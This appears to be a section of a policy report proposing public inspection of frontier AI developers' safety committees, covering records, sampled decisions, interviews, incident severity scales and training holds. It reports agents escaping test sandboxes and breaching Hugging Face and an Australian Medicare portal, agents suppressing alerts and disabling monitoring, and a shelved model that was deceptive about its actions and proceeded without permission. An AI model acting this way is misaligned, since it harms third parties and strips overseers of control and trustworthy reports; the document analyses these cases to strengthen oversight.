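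### Public inspectors and private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine how the whole company makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

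To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Some of the authors work at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would probably gain business from the plan.

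The safeguards seem sound, but a private auditor can't order a company to stop training a model. Public inspectors could choose which decisions to examine, hire accredited auditors for the technical checks, and act on the results.

### The charter and the records

The inspectorate would first approve the committee's charter, as ONR does in the UK. The charter would state:

- which decisions the committee must review, with no "may";
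- who sits on it, including at least two people who have no financial stake in the developer and don't report to anyone responsible for building or selling models;
- who can overrule it, and that this person must send written reasons to the board and the inspectorate within 24 hours;
- how members record dissent, and how any employee can put a concern on the agenda without a manager's approval.

Independence is difficult to arrange because the people who understand the models mostly work on them. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that OpenAI put its safety department under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety engineers an earlier say in decisions about models, products and launches. Early involvement helps because a reviewer who hears of a problem a week before launch can do little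 about it. But the change also means that safety staff and researchers answer to the same executive, so a committee made up of both would need members from elsewhere to be independent.

An internal audit team could check the committee between inspections. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need such a team, with a head who reports directly to the board. The team would tell the directors whether the company's risk management works, and whistleblowers could report concerns to it. The auditors would still be employees, and a board that doesn't want bad news can ignore their findings. An inspector could therefore ask for the last few internal audit reports and check what the board did about each one.

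For every decision, the developer would keep the committee paper as members received it, the time they received it, their comments, the votes, any conditions, and the name of the person who decided. The inspectorate would get a copy within 14 days. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended storing records of AI agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter later. Developers could store committee minutes the same way at almost no cost.

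Developers need a standing duty to give inspectors access to these records, because asking for them case by case is slow. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the allegation in California's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, but even if it is right, two months of correspondence produced no agreed account of what happened. The duty must also cover the right legal entities. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined OpenAI in a subpoena to include its nonprofit foundation, affiliates and board members. An inspection law would need to be as broad, because OpenAI's board-level safety committee belongs to the foundation.

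### Disagreement that nobody writes down

To keep committee members from removing their doubts from the minutes, the inspectorate could promise never to treat a recorded objection as evidence against the company. It could also treat a missing record as a breach.

But an inspectorate can't make that promise on behalf of the courts. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case, Boone reports, and lawyers will tell any company in that position that its minutes can become exhibits. A law could bar the use of members' opinions in lawsuits but still allow the use of the facts, the test results and the committee's decision. This would protect a member who wrote "I don't trust this test" but not a manager who hid the test's result. It would also withhold some useful evidence from people with a genuine claim. That drawback seems acceptable, because without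 protection members probably wouldn't write their opinions down at all.

### Choosing the decisions

The inspector would sample four kinds of decision.

| Decision | What to read | Sign of weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training a model | Evidence about its behaviour so far; conditions for stopping | Training continued before the committee answered, or nobody could measure the stopping conditions |
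| Let employees use it | The access it gets; the monitoring in place | The committee reviewed a narrower use than the one staff were given |
| Release it | Test results; remaining risks; changes between drafts | Results arrived after the company had announced a date |
| Make an exception to the safety framework | The reason, the approver and the expiry date | Someone reinterpreted a rule after breaking it |

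Exceptions to a safety rule can be hard to recognise because a company may describe one as an interpretation. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had broken California's AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. An inspector could look for a dated document in which the Safety Advisory Group adopted OpenAI's reading. If the group did so before reviewing the model, the company at least followed a rule it had settled on. If no such document exists, the group may have approved the release without knowing which rule applied.

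The committee's agenda lists only what reached the committee, so the inspector needs a second list to find what didn't. That list could come from the company's computing records, because large training runs use a lot of expensive hardware and are hard to leave out of the accounts. The inspector would take the year's 20 largest runs and check whether the committee reviewed each one. Brundage and colleagues include computing allocation among the information that auditors should see.

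The inspector would select entries from the two lists: every exception, every decision on which members disagreed or a manager overruled them, and a random sample of the rest. The company shouldn't learn which entries the inspector chose until the inspector asks for the files.

### Reading the argument

A run of approvals says even less about a committee at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. With 12 release decisions a year and the same assumed return rate of 5%, the chance that a sound committee goes a year without a single objection is

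$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54.$$

If one committee in ten approves everything, a year of unbroken approvals raises the chance that the inspector is looking at such a committee from 10% to about 17%. The chance that a sound committee would approve every decision falls below 5% only after 59 decisions, which would take nearly five years. By then the models, the members and probably the safety framework would all have changed. Adding decisions on training and internal use would increase the count, but several of them would concern the same model.

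The inspector therefore has to read the arguments. For each sampled decision, a specialist would list the claims that the case for going ahead depends on, such as "our monitoring would detect an agent that left its test environment". The specialist would then find the evidence for each claim, choose the claim with the weakest evidence, and check whether any committee member had questioned it. It is a bad sign if, within two days, an outsider who doesn't know how the decision turned out finds a serious gap that the committee missed.

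How much a developer should have to prove is disputed. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to show regulators that their activities keep major risks below set thresholds, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. OpenAI says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, so a good result can't certify a model as safe.

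These are good reasons not to hold a committee to a figure like 1 in 100,000, and Wasil and colleagues offer their numbers only as illustrations. The developer can still bear the burden of proof without such a figure. An inspector can ask whether the paper the committee reviewed set out what was still unknown, and what the committee required as a result, such as a smaller run first or fewer permissions for the model.

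### Confidential interviews

The inspector would choose whom to interview, and no manager or company lawyer would sit in on the interviews. Interviewees would include committee members, the people who wrote the sampled papers, researchers who had raised objections, the staff who respond to monitoring alerts, and people who had left the company in the past year. Confidentiality agreements with the company would not apply to these interviews.

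The most useful question an inspector could ask may be which safety measures people recommended but didn't get. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important before the July attack on Hugging Face. An inspector who had asked this question in June might have learnt of the gap before the attack. California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Interviews would be the best way to test that claim, because employees who have learnt not to raise concerns leave few written records of them.

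Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to score high enough on independent safety culture assessments modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Requiring a score would be a mistake, because NIST's staff scored well while most of its safety programmes weren't working. But the IAEA's method also includes observation, interviews and a review of past decisions, and an inspectorate could use all of these without setting a pass mark.

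A team at an AI developer may have only five or six people, so even an anonymous remark can identify the speaker. The inspectors would have to group small teams together in their report and leave out some identifying details, even when these would strengthen a finding.

### Corrections after an incident

For each serious incident, the inspector would establish when it happened, when anyone at the company first noticed it, when the committee heard about it, when the company told those affected, and when someone independent confirmed that the correction worked. A named manager would have to explain any long gaps.

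An inspector could also test whether the developer follows its own rules. In August 2026 OpenAI said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule, which covers training and testing with tools for OpenAI's more capable models. An inspector could check whether the team paused each time such an alert stayed unresolved for more than 30 minutes. This would take little technical knowledge and show what staff do when stopping is expensive.

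OpenAI also replayed the July attack through its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when they had broken into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is a sensible test, but engineers who build a system after an incident will make sure it catches that incident. A harder test would use incidents the engineers hadn't studied. An inspector could pick 20 at random from the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has reported to California. If the system caught all 20, it could still plausibly miss up to about 14% of similar incidents, and new kinds of incident might be harder to catch.

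### When failures point to management

AI developers and regulators have no agreed scale for the severity of an incident. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control could cover anything from a broken test rule to an attack on a hospital. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported itself and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The inspectorate would need to publish a scale before it started counting. A simple one might have three levels:

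- low: an agent broke the rules of a test but stayed inside its isolated environment;
- medium: it left that environment or interfered with monitoring, but entered nobody else's system;
- high: it entered or changed someone else's system, or exposed private data.

A threshold like the NRC's 12 findings a year would not work, because nobody knows how many findings a well-run AI developer would have. The inspectorate could instead make a management-level finding when it had evidence of any of these:

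1. Managers knew of a serious weakness and had time to fix it, and it contributed to another incident.
2. A manager let a decision go ahead without the review that the charter required.
3. A manager rejected a written safety objection without answering it.
4. A manager punished or threatened someone for raising a concern.

Inspectors would need only one proven case to make a finding if it involved retaliation or was followed by a high-level incident. Otherwise they would need two within a year. The company would have ten working days to correct factual errors before the inspectorate published the finding with its reasons.

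*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) supports looking beyond the person who made the last mistake. It applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents involve the whole organisation and that an operator's error is a product of the operator's surroundings. The criteria require evidence of something a manager knew or did, which answers the possible objection that this view makes management guilty of everything. This requirement would miss managers who deliberately avoided finding out, unless inspectors could show that the charter had required someone to tell them.

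### Responses up to a hold

| Response | When to use it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Any management-level finding | The inspector confirms the correction |
| Binding plan with deadlines | The developer missed a correction, or has a second finding | An independent test shows that the correction works |
| Outside members on the committee | Managers bypassed the committee, or it missed obvious gaps | Two inspections find that objections change decisions |
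| Hold on one kind of work | A serious weakness remains, such as poor isolation of agents in tests | The safeguard passes a test that the inspectorate chose |
| Hold on the next release or larger training run | Managers still haven't corrected the weakness, or the records are unreliable | The board explains what has changed, and records and interviews bear it out |

A hold on release gives managers a commercial reason to cooperate, as the limit on production did at Boeing. But the inspectorate would need to stop the tests or the training run to deal with a weakness in testing, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

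A hold on training is technically simple. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Deciding fairly when to impose a hold is harder, because rivals keep training and a mistaken hold could lose the developer its lead. Each hold should therefore lapse after 14 days unless the inspectorate gives fresh reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal quickly to a judge. Work on fixing the problem would continue during the hold.

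Scholefield and colleagues propose giving a similar power to an international network of government AI safety institutes, which could pause development if audits found unacceptable risk. An international agreement would address the complaint about rivals better than a national law, but would take much longer to negotiate.

### Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

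Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents the government released in November. The breach happened on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing its agents' past activity. On September 10 the team emailed a "security vulnerability" report to an address for public tip-offs. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The government was also slow, and the prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email.

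Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave an Australian parliamentary inquiry two explanations. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Both explanations are believable, but together they suggest that nobody with wider responsibilities took charge for a month. This happened after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had good reason to expect that outsiders would want to know about the breach.

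Internal records would determine whether this is a management-level finding. The security team's messages between August 12 and September 10 would show which executives knew, whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee was told, and whether anyone argued for telling Australia sooner. The third criterion would apply if an executive read such an argument and ignored it. If the security team told no one else in the company, the fault lies in the rules for passing such news upwards.

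OpenAI has shown some signs of improvement. It told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, shortly before Kwon appeared at the inquiry on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. But one prompt notice in the week before a public hearing is weak evidence of how the company will act without public scrutiny. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't told it, so an inspector couldn't rely on complaints from victims to find such cases.

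### Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests

In the Hugging Face case, inspectors would examine the decision to run the test. The Los Angeles Times reports that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The replay gives this some support, because it suggests that better monitoring would have left staff more than a day to intervene. The company's admission about its researchers would be even more serious if they had asked for that monitoring before July, rather than reaching their view in hindsight. The public record doesn't show when they reached it, but an email or planning document probably would.

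According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable the new monitoring. The company found and disclosed this weakness itself, which counts in its favour. An inspector would ask whether the committee had assumed the agents couldn't interfere with the monitoring when it approved their internal use.

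Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The announcement followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

This shows that Anthropic is willing to look for its own failures and publish them, but that some went undisclosed for months. Its internal records would show when an employee first noticed each breach and what the Responsible Scaling Officer did next. Inspectors could also test the search by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it found. If it missed half of them, finding no real incidents would be weak evidence that there were none. Ranking the two companies by the number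 of incidents they have disclosed would be wrong, because a company can keep its number low by not looking.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It said it first wanted to run smaller tests, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. It restarted the run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

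On September 20 an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reports. Detection was much better than in the Medicare breach, but containment had failed again, a month after OpenAI announced that it had strengthened containment. An inspector would want to read the paper that justified the August restart, to see whether it claimed that agents couldn't reach the internet and who had checked this.

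The best public evidence that internal review can stop a product is OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. It also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

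People objected and the company gave up a launch, which is what a working review process should produce. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, safety and commercial interest both favoured cancelling, and the case is weaker evidence of what happens when they conflict. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI already had a strong product on sale. The inspector would need to know when the researchers first objected, whether managers had resisted, and whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation or heard about it afterwards.

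### What carries over from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, that software is hard to detect, that people disagree about the risks, and that AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people consider, and show which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

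Much of the criticism concerns weapons and treaties, and has little bearing on whether a committee reads its papers. People under pressure to deliver a pump or an AI model can dismiss a colleague's doubts in much the same way. The differences between the industries matter more for the inspectorate's powers and timetable.

An AI developer has no licence that a regulator could revoke, so an inspectorate's powers would have to come from a statute or be a condition of something else the developer wants. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts. Another opportunity is a corporate restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the terms that the attorneys general set. But restructurings are rare and a developer can turn down a contract, so neither replaces a statute.

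The NRC's three-year interval between team inspections is too long for AI developers, since one with 12 releases a year would make 36 release decisions in that time. Safety frameworks also go out of date. OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework came as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-moving subjects such as governance and culture, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, which seems right. The duties to record dissent and answer objections can stay the same however much the models change.

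Qualified inspectors are scarce, but the inspectorate might not need many. Suppose an inspection covers ten decisions at 40 hours each, 30 interviews at four hours each and six incidents at 30 hours each, plus 100 hours for planning and the report. That totals 800 hours, or 1,600 a year if each developer is inspected twice, which is somewhat more than the NRC's staff planned for routine inspection of a two-reactor site. Inspecting six developers would take the equivalent of about six full-time inspectors, though no single person would have all the skills. Recruitment would be harder, because most people who can judge these arguments work for developers or hope to, and long waiting periods would exclude many of them.

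Developers will also object that the files contain trade secrets, and some files do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality terms. The board and, where appropriate, the regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. The objection is weaker for committee minutes, because a competitor would learn much less from a record of who disagreed with whom than from technical files. ITPro reports that OpenAI has already agreed to let outside assessors see even unreleased models, source code and training data where their work requires it.
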